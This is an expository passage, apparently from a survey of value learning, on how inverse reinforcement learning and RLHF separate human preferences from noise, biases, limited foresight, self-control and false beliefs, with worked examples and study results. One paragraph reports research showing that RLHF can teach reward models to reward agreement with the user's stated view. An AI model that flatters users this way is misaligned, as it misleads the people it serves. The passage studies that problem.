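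If the designer suspects that a particular cue sways choices, they can add it to the choice formula and measure its effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots. They fitted a score for each chatbot and a weight for each feature of an answer's presentation. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. The increase in odds fell to 11% once they also accounted for length and language. Adjusting for formatting moved one model, mistral-large-2512, from third place to 24th.

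The weight doesn't show whether the effect of bold text is a bias. Readers may like how bold text looks, or they may find a well-organised answer more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside tests of ability, but the comparison didn't show that the adjusted rankings were better.

Fewer people would defend a preference for being agreed with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters tend to reward answers that endorse the view in the prompt, a reward model can learn to reward agreement. Including prompts from both sides of an issue doesn't solve this, because these raters tend to favour whichever side the prompt takes.

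### A rocket with an unreliable engine

A learner can sometimes tell noise from a preference if it knows where the noise comes from. Armstrong's example is a pilot who must fly to a space station and stop there. In the original set-up of *Goal completion*, the pilot loses one point each turn, and another ten for changing speed by two units in a single turn, which is uncomfortable. The pilot would lose 11 points by braking hard once but only two by braking gently twice, so the pilot brakes gently. The learner knows that the pilot wants to arrive quickly, but it has to infer the discomfort from the pilot's behaviour.

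Armstrong then makes the engine unreliable, so that 5% of the time it delivers one unit less than the pilot asked for. The pilot needs to lose two units of speed, and the learner sees the rocket slow by one unit and then by one more. Perhaps the pilot dislikes hard braking and asked for two gentle brakes, or perhaps the pilot asked for a hard brake, the engine fell short, and the pilot then asked for the missing unit.

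A pilot who dislikes hard braking would produce this sequence with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A pilot who doesn't mind it would do so with probability 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%. The sequence is therefore 19 times as likely to come from a pilot who dislikes hard braking as from one who doesn't mind it.

Whether the learner accepts that conclusion depends on its prior, the probability it assigned to each explanation beforehand. Priors usually favour simple explanations, and a pilot with no opinion about hard braking is simpler than one who dislikes it. Suppose the prior favours the simpler pilot by 100 to 1. After one flight, noise is still about five times as likely as dislike. After a second flight with the same pattern, the odds favour dislike by 3.6 to 1, and after a third, by about 69 to 1.

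Armstrong worries that the learner will underestimate how complex human wants are and dismiss some of them as accidents. In *Goal completion*, he suggests not penalising complexity up to some reasonable number of wants. Only wants that matter in the situation should count towards that number. The pilot may also like chocolate, but this doesn't affect the flight, so adding it to an explanation shouldn't make the explanation more likely.

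A learner can also err in the opposite direction by inventing a separate want for every action in every situation. Such a learner will explain the pilot's behaviour perfectly but may go badly wrong in a new situation, as *goal completion algorithm ideas* points out. The post suggests telling the learner some of the preferences directly. If the designers say they price a human life at $5.8 million, for example, the learner can treat small departures from that figure as noise instead of looking for a reason behind each one. This works only if the designers have stated the right figure.

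The rocket calculation also depends on knowing how often the engine fails. If the engine fell short half the time, both explanations would predict the two gentle brakes equally well. An engineer can test an engine separately, but it is harder to measure how often a person makes mistakes. The nearest equivalent is to give people a task whose goal the learner already knows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tried this with seven people moving around a grid. Slippery controls made it difficult to demonstrate a route, but comparing two routes was easy. Fitting β this way improved the learner's inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people were already close to optimal at those.

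A want that the learner has no way to represent can look like noise. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible goals doesn't include staying close to the table, so no goal on the list explains the pushes well, and its estimate of β falls. Most learners would then treat the person as erratic. Bobu and colleagues designed their robot to treat a low β as a sign that its list lacks the person's goal. They warn that this can fail when some goal on the list nearly explains the person's behaviour, because the missing want then looks like slight noise. A longer list of goals makes such near misses more likely, and the robot needs much more human input to detect them.

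### What the pilot does next

A slip differs from a wrong plan in what the person does afterwards. In Armstrong's example, the pilot is approaching the station. With a perfect engine, the best plan would be to accelerate for three more turns and then brake. Because this engine sometimes falls short, the pilot should start braking now to avoid overshooting, but accelerates instead.

If the pilot accelerated by mistake, they should try to undo it by braking on the next turn. An overconfident pilot, who believes that the engine never fails, will keep accelerating as planned and then make desperate corrections if the engine falls short. Those corrections might look like a taste for elaborate manoeuvres, but on flights when the engine happens to work perfectly, the overconfident pilot will dock without any manoeuvres, while a pilot who enjoyed them would perform them anyway.

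A pilot who carries on may be overconfident, or may not want to dock at all. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the extra acceleration could also be a sensible gamble. If a turn with a hard brake loses ten points and any other turn loses one, saving a turn is worth the risk when the chance of needing a hard brake is below about 11%.

Armstrong raises a harder case, in which the pilot is overconfident but has picked up habits that compensate for it. This pilot might approach much too cautiously and then manoeuvre recklessly near the station, where errors are easier to correct. Armstrong says it isn't clear how an AI would interpret this behaviour.

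People also leave some slips uncorrected. A shopper who picked up the £3 chocolate bar by accident may not notice, or may decide that returning it isn't worth the trouble. A shopper who does return it may have changed their mind rather than made a mistake. The test works best when mistakes are obvious and easy to reverse, and when the learner can watch the same person many times.

To recognize slips, a value learner also needs a record of what happened after the rater answered. Christiano and colleagues stored only the two video clips and the rater's answer, so a learner using their data can't tell whether the rater immediately regretted a click. An undo button would help, and asking raters for their reasons can also expose some slips.

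### Adjusting β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues, who lowered β for comparisons that looked biased to a language model, used this formula:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. For CogBias, the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. With these settings, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002.

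Setting β to 0.002 means treating the person's choice as almost random. This is a poor description of someone with a bias, who reliably picks the wrong option. The low β still helps because it gives the comparison almost no effect on the reward model, so in practice the method filters out suspicious choices and learns from the rest.

Three of the four simulated comparisons for each training question favoured the biased answer. With any fixed β, the reward function that best fits a three-to-one majority puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of that lead but can't reverse it, so the models trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all did about equally badly. Assigning β at random didn't help either.

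Before this training, the language model chose the unbiased answer to 42.4% of the CogBias test questions. Horter and colleagues also varied the share of biased comparisons:

| Biased to unbiased comparisons in training | Unbiased answers after training with β = 1 | Unbiased answers after training with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

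The adjusted model beat the untrained one even when five-sixths of the comparisons were biased. However, the adjustment hardly helped with biases that were barely detectable by the judge, the language model that estimates D.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the judge is right with probability *a*, and the method discards every comparison that the judge calls biased. The method then keeps a fraction *a* of the unbiased comparisons and 1 − *a* of the biased ones. If there are three biased comparisons for each unbiased one, the remaining comparisons favor the unbiased answer only if *a* is greater than 3(1 − *a*), which means above 75%. At five to one, the threshold rises to about 83%. The 75% threshold fits the three-to-one experiment, where the judge was less than 80% accurate on every bias that showed almost no improvement.

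Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges. They added random errors until the judge was right only 57% of the time, and found that its average correct adjustment to β was still slightly larger than its average wrong one. But they calculated this from the β values without training a new model, and comparing averages doesn't account for how many biased choices a weak judge lets through.

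The other dataset, BRU, has 205 questions, but only 21 were in the test set. The adjusted model gave the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed-β models. It also did 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with so few test questions, that difference wasn't statistically significant.

In a further experiment on BRU, the judge looked only at the question, and β depended on how likely that question was to provoke a bias. The model gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. Judging only the question gives people who avoided the bias the same low weight as people who fell for it.

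Horter and colleagues used known right answers to score the models and, for CogBias, to choose k and θ. Their training data also contained at least one comparison favouring the right answer to each question. Real raters may all share a bias, and a perfect filter would then leave no comparisons to learn from. For a cue like bold text, which has no agreed right answer, the judge's opinion would determine which choices the learner ignores.

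## Limited planning, attention and self-control

A person who looks only two steps ahead will walk into the same trap whenever it lies three steps away. Unlike random noise, this kind of mistake doesn't average out. However, a designer who knows roughly how human thinking is limited can build that limit into the planner and leave its strength unknown. The learner then estimates both the strength and the reward function from the person's choices. This is easier than learning the whole planner, since the learner only has to fit a few numbers to describe the limit.

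### Temptation on the way to a café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this idea to people who give in to temptation. Its planner uses hyperbolic discounting, which counts a reward that is d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person would rather wait the extra day. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in IRL, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay, so it never produces such reversals.

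A *naive* planner expects to stick to today's plan. A *sophisticated* planner foresees the change of mind and plans around it.

The main example is a hungry walker in a small town with a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a donut shop. Suppose a donut is worth 10 when the walker eats it and −8 one step later, a total of 2. The café meal is worth 2 and then 8, a total of 10. One donut branch is three steps from the start. The other is four steps away, on the direct route to the café, which is six steps away. A detour that avoids both branches reaches the café in eight steps. With k = 1, the options look like this:

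| Where the walker stands | Nearer donut branch | Donut branch on the route | Café, direct route | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| At the door of the branch on the route | – | 6.00 | 2.67 | – |

Alice, a naive planner, sets off for the café by the direct route. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth more than twice as much to her as the café, so she goes in. Beth, a sophisticated planner, knows that she would end up in the donut shop if she took the direct route. A donut is worth only 0.67 to her at the start, so she takes the detour.

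A learner that sees only Alice's walk has to explain why she ignored the nearer branch and walked farther for an identical donut. She may simply choose very erratically. She may also be naive, in which case the café must be worth more to her than the donut, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop. If the learner knows every number except the café's later benefit, any benefit between about 5 and 21 fits the walk when k = 1, but only one between about 2.2 and 3.0 fits when k = 0.2. The learner therefore has to weigh combinations of k and reward, and if it starts by treating all values as equally likely, it will favour the larger k, because more rewards fit the walk. Evans and colleagues built a learner that jointly weighs tastes, beliefs, noise and type of planner.

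Even a good estimate of k doesn't explain why the person discounts. A perfectly patient person would behave in much the same way if their guesses about future rewards were less accurate the further off the rewards were. Suppose rewards have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the error in a guess about a reward t steps away has a variance of αt. The best estimate then shrinks the guess to 1/(1 + αt) of its size, which is the hyperbolic formula again. Better forecasts would help the patient person but not someone who is actually impatient.

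Evans and colleagues also compared their learner with human observers. In one test, a walker ate at the donut chain twice and took the long detour to the café once. A learner without hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Their learner gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 27 of 50 human observers (54%) agreed. That split is too close to even to show what most people would think, but it suggests that many observers weren't simply counting meals.

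Another 120 people, who had already seen the walker go straight to the café twice, rated possible explanations for a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Observers without this background more often suggested that the walker had wrong information or preferred one branch to the other. The learner ranked temptation below those explanations too. This agreement shows that the learner reasons somewhat like a human observer, but human observers can also be wrong about what somebody wants.

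An extra opportunity to do a task can help to tell a naive person from a sophisticated one. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) shows that it can make a naive person finish later. Suppose a chore takes 4 units of effort today or 9 on Friday, and the person counts future effort at half. They do it today, because 4 is less than 4.5. If they can also do it on Wednesday for 6 units, a naive person puts it off until then, because 6 units in the future count as 3. On Wednesday, though, the choice is between 6 units now and Friday's 9, which count as 4.5, so they wait again and do the chore on Friday. A sophisticated person foresees this and does it today. With other tasks, an extra opportunity can make a sophisticated person, but not a naive one, act earlier.

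### The effort of resisting

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models temptation as a conflict between two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and its reward is 1 for a donut and 0 for a kale smoothie. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and its reward is −1 for the donut, which breaks a diet, and 1 for the smoothie. If the person resists the donut, the model subtracts ψ (psi) times the lost system 1 reward from the system 2 reward for the smoothie. The person compares −1 for the donut with 1 − ψ for the smoothie, and chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 2.

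When the person chooses tomorrow's snack, system 1 discounts the donut more heavily, so resisting it takes less effort. With the discount factors that Peysakhovich used in simulations, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the threshold for ψ rises to 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 will therefore eat a donut now but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

The simulated people walked around a grid containing one donut and one smoothie. They usually avoided the donut, but ate it if they started close to it. Standard IRL inferred that they liked donuts, even when given plenty of data and the true discount factors. An assistant using that result would give them a donut when the alternative was nothing, which would leave them worse off by system 2's standard. A learner with the right model of self-control recovered both sets of rewards well.

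This counts as a success only if system 2's goals are what the person really wants, which Peysakhovich says is an assumption. Evans and colleagues assume something similar when they judge the café by its full value rather than its discounted value. Someone who thinks the pleasure of a donut matters as much as a diet could accept the model and still disagree about which snack the assistant should order.

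### Limited foresight

People also seem to look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into IRL and tests the resulting method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

Their method learns one reward function and several policies. In the road-crossing task, the policies add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and each uses a rough estimate for everything after that. Another neural network looks at the current situation and decides how much weight to give each policy. The researchers measured how often each method correctly predicted a person's next action in episodes it had not seen:

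| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, which assumes unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several planning depths, with one mix for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planning depths, with a mix that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling foresight improved the predictions but hardly changed the conclusions about what people wanted. The new reward function correlated with the standard one at about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as well or only slightly better. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the better predictions don't show that either inferred reward function is right.

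The method also may not measure how far people really look ahead. Planning depth varied less in more anxious people, but this relationship was not statistically significant after Kim and colleagues accounted for how well people did at the task. In the highway task, the estimated change in depth near another car differed considerably between training runs. The researchers suggest putting people under time pressure to see whether the estimated depth falls.

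### Limited attention

A driver can't attend to everything on a road, and most of it doesn't matter. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices some objects and plans as if the others weren't there. The driver tends to choose the set of objects with the highest score:

score = how well the resulting plan works on the real road − number of objects noticed + bias

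The bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice certain kinds of object. In a simple driving game, the driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. A car that drives onto ice slips sideways 40% of the time. If there is a parked car on one side of the ice, about one crossing in five ends in a crash. A crash leaves the driver 200 points worse off than reaching the goal, so driving onto the ice loses about 40 points on average. The driver loses one point for noticing the ice. A driver with a bias of −10 against noticing ice will usually notice this patch, but one with a bias of −100 will usually miss it.

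Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. They did well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that most drivers notice parked cars regardless of their biases, so their driving reveals little about their bias for parked cars.

They then gave standard IRL 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice, along with the true rewards and the option of adding a bonus for driving on ice. It still couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the IRL version mostly crossed one and sometimes never reached the goal. In a more realistic simulator with ten recorded traffic scenes, the attention model recovered three other biases from 80 simulated drives, or about 12 minutes of driving.

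All of these drivers were simulated, and the learner knew their rewards, so the experiments test only half of the joint problem of inferring both rewards and biases. A learner that knows neither may struggle to tell a driver who didn't notice the ice from one who enjoys sliding on it.

A learner can tell people what to pay attention to instead of estimating what they noticed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to a robot carrying a cup of coffee. People showing the robot how to move may think about the laptop on the table and forget to keep the cup away from a bystander. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations covered poorly and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks people to choose between pairs of movements that differ in those features, and before each question it tells the person which feature to focus on.

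The choice formula has a separate β for each feature, and a β of zero means that the person ignored the feature. Suppose that movement A stays two units farther from the laptop than movement B but comes one unit closer to the bystander. Each unit of distance from the laptop is worth 1, and each unit from the bystander is worth 3. A person with a β of 1 for both features will pick A 27% of the time. If the person's β for the bystander is zero instead, they will pick A 88% of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes full attention will underestimate how much this second person cares about the bystander.

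In simulations, discarding the unreliable lessons improved the robot's results by an average of 13% after five questions. Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people. Discarding these lessons and giving people the instructions about where to look each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The instructions also made the questions easier to answer.

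In simulations with a single neglected feature, however, directing attention to it helped at first but then made the results worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot learns, but haven't tested this with people. They also made the robot's task easier by telling it which features the demonstrations had neglected.

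### How a short-sighted choice can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows how the person is irrational.

Suppose a distant café is worth 4 to a walker, and a nearby one is worth either 0 or 1. A far-sighted walker goes to the distant café in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether the nearby one is worth 0 or 1. A short-sighted walker who considers only the nearby café stops there if it is worth 1 and keeps walking if it is worth 0, so the learner can find out its value from a single walk.

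Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, whether it is better by 0.2 units or 3. A noisy person with β = 1 picks it 55% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a learner that knows β can work out the size of the difference from how often they choose it. Chan and colleagues proved that in some decision problems a noisy person's behaviour identifies the reward function completely, while a rational person's reveals nothing about it.

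One study tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated decision problems. When the learner observed 30 steps, seven of the eight gave it more information than rational behaviour did, at least at some strengths of the irrationality. The exception was a model in which people weigh gains and losses unequally. In the study's driving simulation, the learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so observing this driver removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty. Observing a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half, because this driver would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed.

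### When the assumed limit is wrong

The learner has this advantage only if it knows the person's limit. If it believes that the short-sighted walker is far-sighted, it will infer from a stop at the nearby café that the walker values this café about as much as the distant one, or more. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat people with other biases as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored those people's behaviour.

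The learner's assumption about a person's limits may not have to be exactly right. In many of the simulations, a learner that knew the type of irrationality but misjudged its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon, also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model.

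Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the assumed planner can distort the inferred rewards. They proved a worst-case result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle. For any dataset and any assumed planner, there is a true planner almost identical to the assumed one for which the inferred reward function's squared error is more than half of the largest possible value.

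Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under milder conditions they proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how badly the assumed planner predicts the person's actions, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The constant c is larger when the probability of the observed actions falls off more sharply around the best-fitting rewards. The main condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, raising the reward further can't make the action more likely again. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they now like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that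 breaks this condition. They also assume that knowing the planner perfectly would be enough to identify the true rewards.

For a person who discounts the future by a factor γ* when the learner assumes γ, they proved that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this limit is 50. A learner that expected all five actions to be equally likely would have a D of at most 1.6. The formula guarantees a D below 1.6 only if the two discount factors are within about 0.002 of each other. It shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but not that a typical model is good enough.

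The experiments are more reassuring. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred rewards. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed. As the assumed planner became more like the players, the inferred reward improved steadily. However, the game's reward function had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and human wants are much more complicated.

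In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) set a stricter standard, under which a learner with unlimited data must be certain to find a reward function that ranks every possible policy in the right order. They prove that a learner meets this standard only if the true planner behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with a reward function that gives the same ranking.

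Unlike a wrong β, a wrong discount factor can fail this test. Suppose a person chooses between 1 unit now and 1.5 units one step later, and counts the later reward at half its value, or 0.75. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will explain the same choices by valuing the later reward at about 0.83, since 0.9 × 0.83 ≈ 0.75. It will predict this choice perfectly. But if the person can have either reward immediately, they will prefer the one worth 1.5, while the learner will choose the one worth 1.

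The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the average error in a few reward parameters, and a small error can still reverse the order of two options close in value. They chose not to bound how well the inferred rewards would work in a new environment, because small errors cause large losses in some environments. A learner that estimates somebody's foresight from their driving is therefore more reliable for helping with similar drives than for helping to plan their retirement.

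### When a quick choice is no mistake

Thinking takes time and effort, and people may reasonably want to save both, so limited thinking can reflect what people want as well as get in the way of it. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and other cognitive scientists developed resource-rational analysis, which treats a person's decisions as the best use of limited mental resources. Banerjee and colleagues build on it when they deduct a point for every object the driver notices.

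The shopper who took the £3 chocolate bar at eye level without looking further may have chosen sensibly. If the shopper is 80% sure that it is the better buy and would lose 50p of value by being wrong, comparing the bars would save 10p on average. If comparing takes 15p worth of effort, the shopper is right not to compare, even though the bar will be the wrong one in one case out of five.

A value learner should therefore keep the value of the chocolate separate from the effort of thinking about it. An assistant can compare prices and ingredients with almost no effort, so it has no reason to copy the shopper's haste. It also shouldn't make the shopper study both bars to settle a choice worth 10p, because answering its questions would take the effort that the shopper was trying to save.

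Raising the stakes can help show whether somebody is saving effort. If the doubts and the effort of comparing stay the same, this shopper should start comparing once a mistake would cost more than 75p. A shopper who simply likes the £3 bar may keep taking it without comparing, but so may one who can't compare, perhaps because the labels are in an unfamiliar language. The test therefore doesn't separate a taste from an inability. It also assumes that the shopper notices the higher stakes.

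Behaviour can't show how much effort is reasonable, either. In the driving model, a driver who loses one point for noticing ice and has a bias of −10 against noticing it behaves exactly like an unbiased driver who finds ice tiring to watch for and loses 11 points for noticing it, even though the first is making a mistake and the second is saving effort. Banerjee and colleagues can call the difference a bias only because they fixed the penalty for noticing at one point per object. This is another normative assumption, and a designer who sets the penalty too low will treat tired or busy people as biased.

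The same question arises with self-control, and the answer affects how an assistant should help. In Peysakhovich's model, a person with ψ = 5 gets −1 from eating the donut. Resisting it and drinking the smoothie gives 1 − 5 = −4. If the effort of resisting counts toward the person's welfare, an assistant that persuades them to resist makes them worse off. It would do better to keep donuts out of the house, because the smoothie is worth the full 1 when there is nothing to resist. If the effort doesn't count, persuasion works just as well as keeping donuts out of the house.

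## Choices made on false or missing information

A person can think carefully, resist every temptation and still choose badly because a label misled them. To allow for false beliefs, a value learner has to separate what the person wants from what they think will happen, but it can't do this from the choice alone because the choice depends on both.

### Two shoppers, one purchase

In the chocolate shop, suppose that the £1 bar certainly contains palm oil, the £3 bar has a 75% chance of containing none, and the two are otherwise the same. To a shopper who wants to avoid palm oil, the advantage of the £3 bar is:

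(believed chance that it has no palm oil × value of avoiding palm oil) − £2

Nadia would pay £6 to avoid palm oil, but she distrusts the label and thinks there is only a 25% chance that it is accurate. Owen would pay £2 and correctly puts the chance at 75%. The expected value of avoiding palm oil is therefore £1.50 for both, so the £3 bar looks 50p worse than the £1 bar. If a pound counts as one unit of reward and β = 1, each of them buys the £3 bar 38% of the time, and observing more purchases under the same conditions won't distinguish them.

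| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Value of avoiding palm oil | £6 | £2 |
| Believed chance that the £3 bar has none | 25% | 75% |
| Buys the £3 bar at present | 38% | 38% |
| Buys it after learning that the chance is 75% | 92% | 38% |
| Buys it after seeing proof that it has none | 98% | 50% |

A shopping assistant should treat Nadia and Owen differently. It should look for a bar that Nadia can trust, but Owen is right to save his money.

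The simplest way to tell beliefs from preferences is to ask people what they believe. If Nadia says there is a 25% chance that the bar contains no palm oil, the learner can divide £1.50 by 0.25 and get £6. But small errors in her answer can change the result a lot, so if she says 15% instead, the learner gets £10. The learner can check her answer by offering her a choice between a prize if a laboratory finds no palm oil in the bar and the same prize with a known probability. The prize is worth the same to her either way, so if she believes 25%, she should choose the known probability once it exceeds 25%.

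The learner could also correct her belief and watch what she does next, as in the last two rows of the table. This works only if she accepts the correction. If proof raises her belief only to 40%, she will value the bar's lack of palm oil at £2.40. A learner that assumes she is now certain will conclude that she would never pay more than £2.40 for it. The correction should also stick to facts, because an argument about how to weigh them might also change her standard of rationality.

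Finally, the learner could watch her in a second shop whose labels she trusts more. Comparing her choices in the two shops shows how many times more likely she thinks the second shop's labels are to be true, but not how likely she thinks either shop's labels are to be true. The learner still needs one setting where it knows what she believes, such as her own kitchen, where she chooses the ingredients.

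A learner can run a similar test on Armstrong's rocket pilot by describing the same acceleration first as "+2" and then as "the highest safe acceleration". A pilot who wrongly thinks +2 is dangerous may refuse it under the first description and accept it under the second. A pilot who finds hard acceleration uncomfortable should refuse it under both. A pilot who just likes the sound of "safe" will also change their answer, so the learner should then explain that the two descriptions mean the same thing. That explanation gives a pilot who had the facts wrong a reason to accept +2 under either description.

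### Inferring beliefs and wants together

A learner can weigh beliefs and wants jointly, as Evans and colleagues' learner did for the walker near the donut shop. Suppose it starts with even odds that a shopper has Nadia's beliefs and wants or Owen's. The shopper sees proof that the £3 bar has no palm oil and buys it. Nadia would buy it 98% of the time and Owen 50%, so the odds move to about 2 to 1 in favour of Nadia's. After three such purchases, they are about 7.6 to 1.

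Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed an early method of this kind in 2018. They attributed people's poor actions to mistaken beliefs about how the environment works, and designed an algorithm to estimate those beliefs (described in Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025). For example, a driver who overestimates how well a car brakes will stop too close to the car in front. A learner that ignores this belief may infer that the driver likes stopping close. In 2020, Gong and Zhang proposed a way to infer both the rewards and the mistaken beliefs of people who give preferences.

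These methods need outside information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares IRL with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers people's wants and beliefs from sequences of decisions. Both fields have more unknowns than data. Suppose a person can be in ten situations and has three actions in each. The choice probabilities give 20 independent numbers, two for each situation, but there are 30 unknown rewards and 270 unknown probabilities for the person's beliefs about where each action leads.

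One solution is to study people whose rewards are known. The survey describes research on professional tennis players that gives the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By fixing the rewards and placing some restrictions on the form beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' suboptimal play.

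Economists more often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. A learner that did this with Nadia would assume she believes the true figure of 75%, divide £1.50 by 0.75, and conclude that avoiding palm oil is worth £2 to her, a third of the real value.

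Even when the learner knows a person's beliefs and discount factor, it needs a known reward to measure the others against. Researchers commonly use an *anchor action*, whose reward they treat as known in every situation. In a study of people reading serial fiction, the anchor action was to stop reading, and the researchers set its reward to zero. If the anchor's reward is wrong, the model can still fit every choice perfectly but give wrong rewards and wrong predictions for new conditions.

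The learner can also observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. In theory, this identifies the rewards up to a constant. But the learner also has to know what the person believes in each environment. Someone who doesn't notice the change will behave as before and provide no new information.

Some newer IRL methods appear to avoid the problem because they use records of what followed each action instead of building a model of how the world works. In their survey, Pranjal Rawat and John Rust point out that this implicitly assumes rational expectations, since the person acted on what they expected to happen rather than on what did happen. They call that assumption dubious. They also note that little work has been done on distinguishing people with irrational beliefs from people who cannot find the best action.

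An observer who knows what an agent wants, and that its beliefs are accurate in the situations where it has been observed, may still not know what it believes about new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. Treatment A succeeds in 40% of them and treatment B in 60%. The AI must now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper constructs two models of the disease that agree about every ordinary patient but differ about the new ones. Under one, A would succeed in 20% of the new patients and B in 80%, while under the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. The same reasoning applies to a person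 who acts on a mental model of cause and effect.

### What raters expect the system to do

In RLHF, a rater's beliefs about the system can affect their answers. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take either of two routes. One is short and runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer and safer. A car that drives perfectly should take the cliff road, but an unreliable car should avoid it. A rater who watches a clip of a car driving safely along the cliff has to guess how well the finished system will drive.

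The usual model of raters leaves out that guess. In it, raters add up the rewards within each clip, a total called the *partial return*. In a newer model, raters judge *regret*, or how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best available ones, and they expect perfect driving after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect driving with whatever driving the rater expects. Their *belief-based preference model* keeps the usual choice formula but replaces each clip's total reward with the total advantage of its actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the rater would expect the system to do in that situation, assuming the system then carries on as the rater expects.

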